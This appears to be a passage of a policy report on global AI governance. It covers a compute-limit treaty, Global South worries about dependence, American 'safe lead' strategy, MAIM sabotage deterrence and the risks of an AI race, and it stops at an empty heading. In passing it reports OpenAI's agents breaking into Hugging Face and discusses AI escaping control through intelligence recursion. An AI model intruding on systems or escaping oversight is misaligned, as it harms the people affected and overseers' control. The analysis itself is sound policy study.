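Countries without frontier developers did little to create these dangers, and a halt could leave them permanently behind. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lends some support to this objection. It would prohibit training any new model with more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility; 16 of these chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would be the first members of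 the governing council, and countries that stayed out could face sanctions. Kestria could not build its own large model, and even a modest government computing centre would have to accept inspectors.

Scher and colleagues reply that the limits would bind the leaders too, and accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For Kestria, a frozen gap would be better than a growing one, though worse than a gap it had a realistic chance of closing.

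Other proposals include fairness from the start. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* calls for reducing global risks, sharing AI's benefits and making major decisions through a legitimate process. The leaders who signed the September call, including the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

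These replies address the economic cost better than the loss of power. Kestria would get its access from the states that already dominate the supply, and it would have no seat on the council from which to object if they withdrew that access. The limits are meant to be temporary, but they could last for decades, and the leading states would strongly influence when they ended. Weaker states therefore have good reason to want voting rights and binding promises of access before they sign, even if they fully accept the danger.

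### Whether the dangers are too uncertain

A finance minister might reasonably prefer to spend money on harms that can be counted, such as the records hospitals are now losing to attackers, since nobody has seen a permanent loss of control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies will develop into that risk, and no settled threshold at which a model becomes dangerous enough to require action.

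In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio invokes the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty about an extreme outcome is a reason for care. The UN panel took a similar position on the Hugging Face breach. It refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks whose probability is hundreds of times lower than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts give for AI.

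This is a sound reply to anyone who treats an unproven danger as no danger. It doesn't settle how much a government should sacrifice, because the remedies are uncertain too. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Independent testing and incident reporting require far smaller sacrifices and would help even if the worst fears proved wrong, so uncertainty is a stronger reason for them than for a halt of several decades.

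Scher and colleagues object that waiting is also risky. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. Dangerous training might eventually need so few chips that inspectors could not find them. A government that had waited for better evidence might then want a treaty that nobody could enforce.

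## The view that dependence on stronger states is the central risk

In many middle powers and developing countries, people who write about AI worry less about what future systems might do than about who owns the present ones. A few foreign companies control the models, chips and cloud services that these countries rely on. Critics fear that these companies will keep taking data and cheap labour from poorer countries while most of the profit goes elsewhere, and that their home governments will use this dependence to pressure the countries that rely on them.

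### The complaint in its holders' terms

*Pushing Back from Big Tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that Africa's four biggest technology economies have each drafted an AI strategy acknowledging that they depend too heavily on Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. According to iAfrica, the drafts from Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya describe this dependence as a threat to security and sovereignty. South Africa's draft did too, but the government withdrew it in April 2026 because the AI tools that helped write it had invented citations.

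That same month, the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) called for African "AI sovereignty in the entire AI ecosystem". The council wants to prevent "digital exploitation" through policies that keep data on the continent, transfer technology to African countries and make suppliers disclose their source code.

Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* describes the exploitation of African workers. Sama, a San Francisco company, paid Kenyans as little as $1.32 an hour to label traumatic material for OpenAI, and doctors have diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of its Kenyan workers. On Remotasks, a platform run by the American company Scale AI, some Kenyans and Nigerians earned less than $1 for over 20 hours of labelling. Developers also gather text in languages such as Igbo and Swahili, train models on it and sell the models back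 to African customers.

The same essay gives an example of political pressure over copyright. South Africa has been trying since 2015 to reform its copyright law, partly to give visually impaired people better access to books. The US Trade Representative threatened to withdraw $2.38 billion in trade benefits over provisions modelled on US law. This resembles the pressure that made Kestria's parliament drop its tax. But the threat was to trade, so owning an AI model would not have protected South Africa.

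India's government makes the economic case in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its Economic Survey of January 2026. It expects most countries to end up as users of AI, while a few decide the technology's direction, standards, cultural leanings and prices. It considers developing frontier models too expensive for India and recommends smaller models for particular sectors. It would also require foreign firms that earn a lot from Indian data to give something back, for example by training models for Indian needs or paying for Indian research.

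*Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report for the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body, is the fullest statement of the view. In it, Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, and Ahmad Bhinder of the DCO describe a concentration of power that reinforces itself. Google, for instance, designs its own chips, runs a cloud service, trains the Gemini models and distributes them through its search engine and Android phones, so newcomers struggle to enter the market at any point. Belli and Bhinder want states to keep enough choice that no supplier can coerce them, but they do not ask for self-sufficiency. They base their position on the right of peoples to self-determination, without claiming that international law already recognises a right to AI sovereignty.

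Belli and Bhinder list twelve things a state needs for AI sovereignty, including data, energy, skilled people and capital. Cybersecurity is on the list, but biological misuse and loss of control have no heading of their own. Belli and Bhinder used the American systems ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to condense their earlier research, which shows how hard it is to avoid depending on American AI.

Few of these official texts rank dependence above catastrophe. India's Economic Survey calls passive consumption "the riskiest position of all", but it is comparing strategies for India, and the same chapter introduces the management of AI's risks with "most importantly". Individual writers and speakers go further. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion article in Rwanda's The New Times, ranks present exclusion above any threat to humanity's future. In an event transcript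 published by Brookings (2025), a speaker from the Pacific accused the AI safety movement of "ignoring present harms and chasing undefined futures" while data centres drain the region's water and power.

### What the Stanford and Carnegie workshop found

On 17 June 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance brought together experts from civil society, industry and academia to discuss AI sovereignty. The Stanford programme's memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), draws on that discussion and both institutions' continuing research. It concludes that concerns about dependence, extraction, market concentration and subordination drive most debate on AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies. Cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents "have not been central to these debates to date".

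The memo's explanation is that people often see these dangers as remote, or as less urgent than economic and political problems and secure access to AI. In poorer countries, the most visible risks include the loss of informal jobs and falling pay for work in global supply chains. Foreign reactions to the US government's decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable model fit this pattern, as most were about an American "kill switch" rather than the model's dangerous abilities. The workshop took place in the same month, so the episode may get more attention in the memo than it would have a year later.

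The organisers think priorities could change as powerful models spread. If widely available AI caused serious harm across borders, such as cyber failures in critical infrastructure, governments might see shared safety as part of their national interest. There are early signs of this. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish president's call for control of frontier models in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both countries had called dependence a threat in their draft policies. But two signatures are a small sample, and the call was partly about access.

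The memo presents no survey or count of national strategies, so its claim about what is central rests on expert judgment. It was written to inform American policy on spreading American AI, so foreign buyers' wants are especially relevant to it. The claim also seems weaker for cyberattack than for biological misuse or runaway agents. The African Union's council expresses concern about cybercrime and the use of AI as a weapon but mentions neither of the other two dangers. India's Economic Survey, however, warns that AI combined with cheap gene-editing kits could let an untrained person engineer a pathogen.

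This difference in priorities makes safety agreements harder to reach. The United States could offer assured access to frontier models in return for safety commitments, but according to the Stanford and Carnegie memo, commitments framed around catastrophe do not appeal to much of the world. Many governments also doubt that an American promise of access would last.

### From exposure to "capacity first"

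Different writers supply different parts of the case for dealing with dependence first. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. People in the countries that build AI write most of the analysis of its risks.
2. They are exposed to different dangers from people who use AI abroad.
3. A state that cannot inspect an AI system cannot judge whether it is safe.
4. States should therefore build their own capacity before they make safety commitments.

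Good evidence supports the claim about who writes the analysis, at least until recently. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) argues that international AI governance enshrines the assumptions of the richer global North. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* says that "safety" at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had narrowed to malicious uses, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and to thresholds for severe risks. Countries of the global South also wanted innovation and inclusion on the agenda. Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* adds that someone has to decide what counts as "a real harm, or an acceptable risk" and which languages safety tests use.

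By 2026 the claim was less accurate, because the UN panel had a wide membership and India hosted that year's AI summit. Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Its first theme is affordable access to AI, and on security it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" without mentioning loss of control. The United States and China both signed, so the mild wording may reflect the leading states' dislike of binding rules as much as the priorities of dependent states.

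The claim about exposure is also true, but it does not show that global dangers matter less to poorer countries. In an invented example, Kestria and a country that builds AI both face a 1% yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic. The epidemic would cost the builder 2% of its income and Kestria 6%, because Kestria has fewer hospital beds. Kestria also faces a 5% chance of losing access to its foreign model, which would cost 1% of its income.

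| Expected yearly loss, as a share of national income | Builder | Kestria |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Loss of access | 0 | 0.05% |

An analyst in the builder country might leave loss of access off the list, and Kestria would be right to object. But relative to its income, Kestria also has three times as much to fear from the epidemic. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* similarly argues that shocks are likely to fall hardest on states with the fewest resources to absorb them. Some African researchers agree that the most advanced systems deserve their countries' attention. Abungu, writing as coordinator of the ILINA Program, an AI governance program, argues this in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

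### What it takes to judge a system

Belli and Bhinder worry about inspection when public services run on closed foreign models, as Kestria's hospitals do. India's Economic Survey calls such models black boxes. It also cites the watchdog AI Lab Watch, which found that large developers hide the reasoning behind their safety evaluations and interpret the results dubiously. A government that has only the developer's word therefore has weak grounds for trusting a model.

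However, being able to inspect a model is not enough to establish whether it is safe, since even developers with full access to their own models cannot be sure how the models will behave. The source code that the African Union's council wants suppliers to disclose would reveal fairly little, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its trained parameters, which are billions of numbers that engineers cannot simply read.

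A state also does not always have to inspect a system itself. It can test a model from outside by giving it tasks, or rely on someone else's tests, as many countries do when they let foreign airliners fly. India's Economic Survey proposes joint evaluations of high-risk models with Britain or the United States. The claim about inspection is more convincing as a claim about trust, because a state that cannot run tests has to choose whose tests to believe, and the main candidates are the developers and their home governments. Kenya's draft policy, as Techpoint Africa describes it, would build up domestic "assurance services", businesses that check AI systems. A small team of testers would cost far less than a national model and would do more to solve this problem.

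### Capacity before commitments

Official texts only partly support the conclusion that capacity should come first. India's Economic Survey recommends building "coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last", but it also says that questions of accountability and safety "cannot be deferred" and that regulation must develop alongside the use of AI. Belli and Bhinder advise governments to build competent institutions before writing more complicated rules, since many countries already have laws they cannot enforce. They also advise governments to treat AI safety as a matter of sovereignty and to cooperate on it. Neither text recommends postponing safety commitments in general.

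Some countries could also go decades without making safety commitments if they had to build capacity first. Zimbabwe's strategy, launched in March 2026, promises "computational sovereignty" but has no dedicated budget, and 60% of the population has no internet access, according to Just Security's essay on African strategies. The Institute for Security Studies (2026) expects Africa's ambitions for governing AI to remain unrealized without massive investment in electricity, connectivity and computing.

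Whether a state should build capacity first depends on the commitment. Reporting serious incidents or joining another country's tests takes a few trained officials, and joint testing would build skills. A binding limit on national computing power is a much bigger commitment. A state that agreed to one without its own experts could not check whether others were complying, or argue effectively for changing the limit later.

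### Sovereignty as a cover for censorship

A government that gains control over AI can also use it against its own citizens. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, by co-authors of Freedom House's report on internet freedom, gives several examples. In Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, a state agency has released a language model trained to understand Thai culture. According to the essay, Thai AI systems are likely to reflect those restrictions. Russia and Belarus plan to develop AI based on "fundamental and traditional values". Iran's national AI platform is meant to keep working even if the country is cut off from the global internet.

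Local knowledge and censorship can go together in the same chatbot. In a November 2025 experiment, the media research lab Gazzetta found that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek contained more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but also suppressed that information more aggressively.

Belli and Bhinder accept that governments misuse the idea of sovereignty in this way, and call the risks "not hypothetical". They reply with four tests for any policy that claims to promote sovereignty:

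- whether it builds real domestic capability and reduces dependence;
- whether it protects fundamental rights and competition;
- whether it lets users switch suppliers;
- whether it keeps systems secure and data protected.

These tests can distinguish between policies that are all described as "sovereignty". Iran's platform, for example, might well reduce dependence on foreigners, but it would fail on rights if the government used it to isolate Iranians. Finding someone suitable to apply the tests is difficult. Belli and Bhinder want organisations such as the DCO to guard against misuse, but the DCO's members are governments, which would be judging themselves. The Just Security essay on human rights recommends human rights impact assessments and consultation with civil society. These would help in Brazil or India, but the essay notes that civil society has very little power to hold authoritarian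 governments to account.

Using foreign models does not reliably avoid censorship either, since China and Vietnam require both foreign and domestic chatbots to follow the party line. The essay also accepts that states have a real interest in controlling how AI systems process sensitive government data. The censorship objection is therefore a strong reason to legally limit how governments use AI, but a much weaker reason to rely on foreign systems.

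### Who profits from independence

Domestic companies can also benefit from talk of dependence. New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025) asks "sovereignty for whom?" and suggests that some national AI projects mainly move public money to technology elites at home and abroad. Under India's proposals, for example, firms that concentrate on "sovereign models" would face lighter data rules than large foreign developers, which gives companies a reason to adopt the label. Belli and Bhinder describe a related practice, "sovereignty washing", in which a supplier moves a few components into the country and sells the result as national control.

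Foreign companies benefit from similar vagueness. Nigeria's strategy promises locally developed AI but also says it is guided by a Google report that recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", and Google sells cloud services. Meta, Microsoft and Google helped create the workshop behind the strategy, and Google committed $2.1 million to carrying it out.

A policy can enrich a local firm and still serve the public. New America's essay cites the researcher Arindrajit Basu, who argues that rules keeping data inside a country are often a rational response to unequal power, because American servers hold most of the world's data and a few companies control it. Such rules might reduce dependence on a foreign supplier and also protect a domestic company from competition. Which effect is larger depends on how the rules are written and whether other local firms can use the data.

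The essay on African strategies recommends naming each harm and its remedy instead of making broad promises of "development". It suggests the same minimum pay for outsourced AI workers as for local workers in equivalent jobs, mandatory mental health care, and independent safety audits. Rules like these would address exploitation more directly than a change of ownership, because a Kenyan-owned labelling company could also pay $1.32 an hour.

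## The view that safety depends on which state leads

Some American strategists and AI developers accept that AI power is unequal but think the inequality can make everyone safer. They argue that a state far enough ahead can slow down at dangerous moments without letting a rival overtake it, and can press other countries to accept safety rules, while a state level with its rival can do neither. On this view, the most important question for a dependent country like Kestria is which leader it depends on.

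### The argument from a safe lead

The best-known early version is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to compete fiercely so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead. It might do so by putting extra work into alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while those systems were rapidly improving their successors. The United States would then negotiate from a position of strength and oversee an international safety regime. Aschenbrenner also cared who built superintelligence first because he feared it could make a dictatorship permanent.

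A state with a 12-month lead that spends four months on safety tests is still eight months ahead, while a state with a two-month lead that runs the same tests ends up two months behind. The size of the lead therefore limits how much time a state can spend on caution without falling behind. The United States may have little such time, since Scher and colleagues put its lead over the nearest Chinese company at about six months. If alignment takes years, the United States would lose that lead before finishing the work.

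The leading state also has to know how far ahead it is. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but AI capability is much harder to measure, and spies may steal an advance soon after a laboratory makes it.

Leading developers have endorsed parts of the argument more recently. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to Rendall and colleagues. In these statements, Amodei and Zuckerberg explain why a lead is valuable but don't promise to use it to improve safety. Amodei's later call for the industry to slow down is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind.

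### How American policy has applied it

A state can widen its lead by slowing a rival as well as by speeding up its own progress. The United States tightened controls on advanced chip sales to China in 2022, and President Trump's second administration extended them, according to Business Today, an Indian magazine.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 extended this approach to friendly countries. It sorted countries into three tiers by access to advanced chips, with close allies at the top and adversaries such as China at the bottom. India, though a partner of the United States, was in the middle tier, below other partners.

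The ranking mattered to India because its plans for AI sovereignty depend on American hardware. The government's IndiaAI Mission is assembling more than 38,000 graphics processors, most of them from Nvidia. Sarvam, the Bengaluru company that many Indians see as their national champion, trained its leading models on thousands of imported Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's software. Pareekh Jain, a consultant, told Business Today that he thinks the main danger is losing future chips, updates and technical support, since contracts protect the machines India already has. A low tier would likewise have limited what India could build next.

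The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, four months after Washington had assigned India its rank. An Indian official planning a data centre, which takes years to build and fill, could reasonably conclude that the next ranking might come just as suddenly.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and calls for turning the American lead into an enduring global alliance. The full text, included in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), offers American chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Partners are expected to follow American export controls. If they sell rivals what American firms may not, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some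 goods made abroad. It also proposes placing new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines and using chips that can reveal which country they are in.

One of the plan's stated aims is to stop rivals "from making our allies dependent on foreign adversary technology". Officials in Nairobi and Delhi also worry about dependence on foreign technology, but the plan evidently treats it as a danger only when the supplier is an adversary.

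The plan says much more about winning than about using a lead for safety. It comes closest to Aschenbrenner's argument in a passage on testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Because the United States leads, the risks in its models are likely to preview what adversaries will have later. This early warning would be a benefit of leadership, but other countries would share in it only if American officials told them the test results.

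Since then the administration has focused on exports. At India's AI summit in 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios presented a programme that would connect partner countries' leading AI companies to American technology. It also offers Peace Corps volunteers and finance through bodies such as the World Bank. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, which describes the programme, reports that many partners still fear an American "kill switch" and recommends combining American and allied technology. India may get more chips under the programme than under the tiers, but American officials would still decide whether the supply continued.

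### Deterrence in place of a winner

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would let any state achieve AI dominance. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for such dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

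Rivals would fear that a state with sole access to superintelligence might develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else's, perhaps even their nuclear forces. They could not rely on that state's promises, so they would rather disrupt its project than wait for it to succeed. A government that expects disruption has less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat of disruption mainly to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A recursion could give one state an enormous lead or escape everybody's control, so even that state's allies would have reason to object.

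The proposal applies to the United States as much as to China. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument published in TIME, asks readers to imagine China in the lead and consider how the United States would react. Aschenbrenner wanted one trusted state to be secure, whereas under MAIM safety comes from every leading state remaining vulnerable.

Hendrycks and Khoja add several measures to make the threats less dangerous:

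- States would agree on a ladder of responses, so that small disruptions came before large ones.
- They would keep talking about which activities they considered intolerable.
- They would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They would eventually add inspections to their own spying and sabotage.

The regime only has to last some years, until states can move to something they can verify.

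The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the mechanism is different. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the nuclear case in a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here I is the cost of mounting the strike, π is the chance that it destroys the enemy's weapons, and D is the damage from retaliation if it fails. With illustrative values of 10 for I, 1,000 for D and 0.5 for π, the prize must exceed 1,020. If the enemy hides its weapons better and π falls to 0.1, the prize must exceed 9,100. Waiting is safer when weapons are more likely to survive a strike and when retaliation would do more damage.

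In a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people, the state that comes second cannot strike back, and both states suffer if the winner loses control, so waiting does not guarantee survival. Roussel and colleagues found that pausing can still be the best choice if the shared catastrophe would be severe enough, but in their game a state that pauses removes its own contribution to the danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival has won. The lack of a second strike therefore does not refute the proposal. Its success depends on whether states can recognise a rival's dangerous project in time and stop it.

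### Whether the threats would work

The most systematic criticism is MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt frontier development. Its author, David Abecassis, also worked on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. No state can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
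2. Rivals can monitor that line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They are believed capable of carrying out the threat.
5. They are believed willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other state hopes to gain.
7. The other state responds to costs and benefits.

Red lines are the main problem, because automation of AI research increases gradually and a government can approach full recursion without taking an obviously forbidden step. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because threats are supposed to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when a threat is justified.

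Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. They also say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react, and that states can begin with spying and add inspections later. The reply weakens the demand for precision, but the comparison with cyberattacks is limited because a recursion might look like ordinary work at a software company, whereas everyone can see a collapsed power grid.

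The next disagreement is over how much sabotage would achieve. The formula above can be adapted by replacing the chance of failure with q, the chance that sabotage ends a project for good, and leaving out retaliation. A project costing 10 is then worth starting for any prize above 10/(1 − q). The prize must exceed 20 if q is 0.5, and 1,000 if q is 0.99. A government that thinks it is competing for control of the world might therefore go ahead unless sabotage were almost certain to succeed.

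Abecassis doubts that it would be. A developer can usually return to a saved version of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing at a slower pace. Abecassis acknowledges that this is a small sample. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and to supply chains that powerful states could block for months or years. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a project that is easy to delay can still be hard to end.

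Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, argue that the threat of sabotage that only delays a state's AI programme might not deter the state, because stopping voluntarily would also mean losing the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still force an ambitious state to spend heavily on protection, and that this spending would reveal its intentions. That would be useful to its rivals, but it would achieve less than preventing the attempt.

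If sabotage only delays AI projects, governments will be tempted to threaten wider attacks, which carry a much greater risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if the projects came to resist sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. Leaving the projects exposed is also risky, because thieves may be able to exploit some of the same weaknesses as a rival state's saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves fear that rogue actors could obtain AI systems that are capable hackers and virologists.

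Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers, including attacks based on poor intelligence, come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are largely right, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate could make a mistaken attack easier to order. Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could detect either more easily, but a line there would also delay beneficial uses of AI.

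### States that can neither lead nor deter

Kestria could benefit from a working deterrence regime without contributing anything to it. If the United States and China prevented each other from gaining lasting dominance, neither would gain it over Kestria. If they also prevented a recursion that might have escaped control, Kestria would be protected from that too.

Kestria would have no say in the red lines, though, and it would share the consequences of enforcing them. The data centre outside its capital belongs to a foreign firm, so a rival of that firm's government might regard it as part of the American or Chinese AI effort. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how states can weaken an adversary's AI by attacking its data centres, electricity or water, and mentions Iran's use of drones against data centres. An attack on the supplier could also stop the model that Kestria's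 hospitals use, even if the attack took place far from Kestria. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that is weak in AI but militarily strong, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

An alliance with the leader would give Kestria more definite benefits, including chips, models, finance and perhaps some protection. In return, Kestria might have to copy American export controls and give up Chinese suppliers. This is probably a good bargain for a government that already trusts Washington. A government that doesn't would want the right to test the models and a binding promise of access, but the Action Plan includes neither.

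Several RAND researchers propose making sabotage and sudden breakthroughs less damaging, which would also help bystanders. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race as a serious danger to the United States itself and propose deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also proposes mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. Kestria could apply the same idea without anyone's permission by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure for hospital referrals.

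### The triple risk of a race

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues made the main challenge to the argument from a safe lead. They identify three dangers in racing to superintelligence: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and the winner may lose control of what it has built. Supporters of American leadership usually have the first in mind, but Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to avoid it makes the other two worse.

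War could begin in several ways. Military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and uncertainty about AI capabilities could lead both sides to believe they would win. A government might also fear that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, and strike while it still could. Much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan, where the United States and China could already end up fighting.

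Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt this scenario. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks on a rival's programme might fail, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think leaders could calculate differently if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The likelihood of war therefore depends heavily on what leaders come to believe about AI, which nobody can yet measure well.

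The argument about loss of control is more direct. A race leaves less time for alignment, diverts money and staff from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes joint research between rivals harder. It can also make great risks seem acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom the paper quotes, fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

Rendall and colleagues also question the steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It would require China to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then to accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. It would also require American leaders to want a safety regime once they had won. And an American monopoly could give superintelligence to a dictator inside the United States, which would defeat the aim of keeping it from dictators.

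Rendall and colleagues think there may not yet be a race. China does not appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and politicians. Public behaviour is incomplete evidence, since a secret programme would look the same from outside. But if they are right, the United States already has some of the security that Aschenbrenner wanted, and could be more cautious now.

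Their preferred remedy is for states to share alignment methods. This does not require trust, because each state has reason to prevent its rival from losing control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging, but some alignment methods might also make a rival's AI more useful, and a government would hesitate to share those.

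### Whether a lead has paid for caution

To use its lead for safety, a state must give up some of that lead, and there is little sign that the United States has done so. The Action Plan would spend money on safety. It proposes research into how AI models work and how to control them, tests of frontier models, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. But it does not call for developers to wait for the results. It would also remove regulations that hinder AI and limit some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules.

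Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. In early 2025, the administration targeted most of the federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety, as part of its drive to dismiss recently hired officials. It has also cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate, even though a lead was supposed to allow more caution.

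The US government has given up some of its lead for other purposes. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models limited foreigners' access and did not slow development.

This evidence covers one country and less than two years of one administration. Aschenbrenner expected the leading state to use its lead during an intelligence explosion, and a government that ignores the danger now might take it seriously then. But it would need experienced evaluators and a plan for stopping, and it could hardly assemble either in a few weeks.

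Caution may also set a country back less than both sides assume. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, that a country's gains from AI depend on what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. A government that accepted this would manage risks to compete, and would not need a large lead before it began.

Supporters of American leadership could make their claim easier to test by saying in advance which findings would lead the United States to pause, and for how long. India and other countries that Washington wants in its alliance could ask for such a commitment before they join.

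## The view that smaller states should act together

A single country that asked Washington for such a commitment would have little to bargain with. Some researchers think a group of middle powers could get further by pooling their markets, engineers, computing power and diplomatic weight. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power on its own can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep a real choice.

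Supporters hope that acting together would serve both sovereignty and global safety. A group with several suppliers would be harder to coerce, and one with its own experts could test dangerous models and insist on safety terms. Whether it would serve both goals depends on its purpose. Some want it to build an alternative to American and Chinese technology, some want it to bargain with the leaders in AI, and others want it to enforce limits on superintelligence.

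### A third stack

A "stack" is the whole set of chips, cloud services, models and applications behind an AI system. The memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance discusses a "third stack" that middle powers could assemble from open-source models and varied hardware. Participating countries would agree on common standards for the AI they buy and use. This would turn many small markets into one large one, and their combined spending would give them leverage. The European Union's policies on regulation and technology follow a similar logic.

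According to the memo, members would face serious collective-action problems. If the group released open-weight models, for instance, Kestria could download them without having helped fund them, so its finance minister would be tempted to let others pay. Washington might also treat an independent stack as a threat to national security and offer individual members separate deals. Good terms for two or three of the largest buyers could break up the group.

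The cost depends on how good the models have to be. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has estimated that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for roughly $500 billion over four years, but he doubts that their treasuries would borrow so much for a speculative project. A cheaper plan would be to stay a few months behind the leaders and release the models openly. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Washington would object to this for two reasons. If an open copy always arrived four months after the leading American model, the United States would have only that long to prepare defences before terrorists and hostile states had the same abilities, and American companies would have only that long to sell exclusive access.

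The two goals can conflict here, because nobody could recall a frontier-level open model after its release. A stack of "good enough" models for hospitals and tax offices would be cheaper and safer, though members would still depend on the leaders for the hardest tasks. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

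### Bargaining as a group

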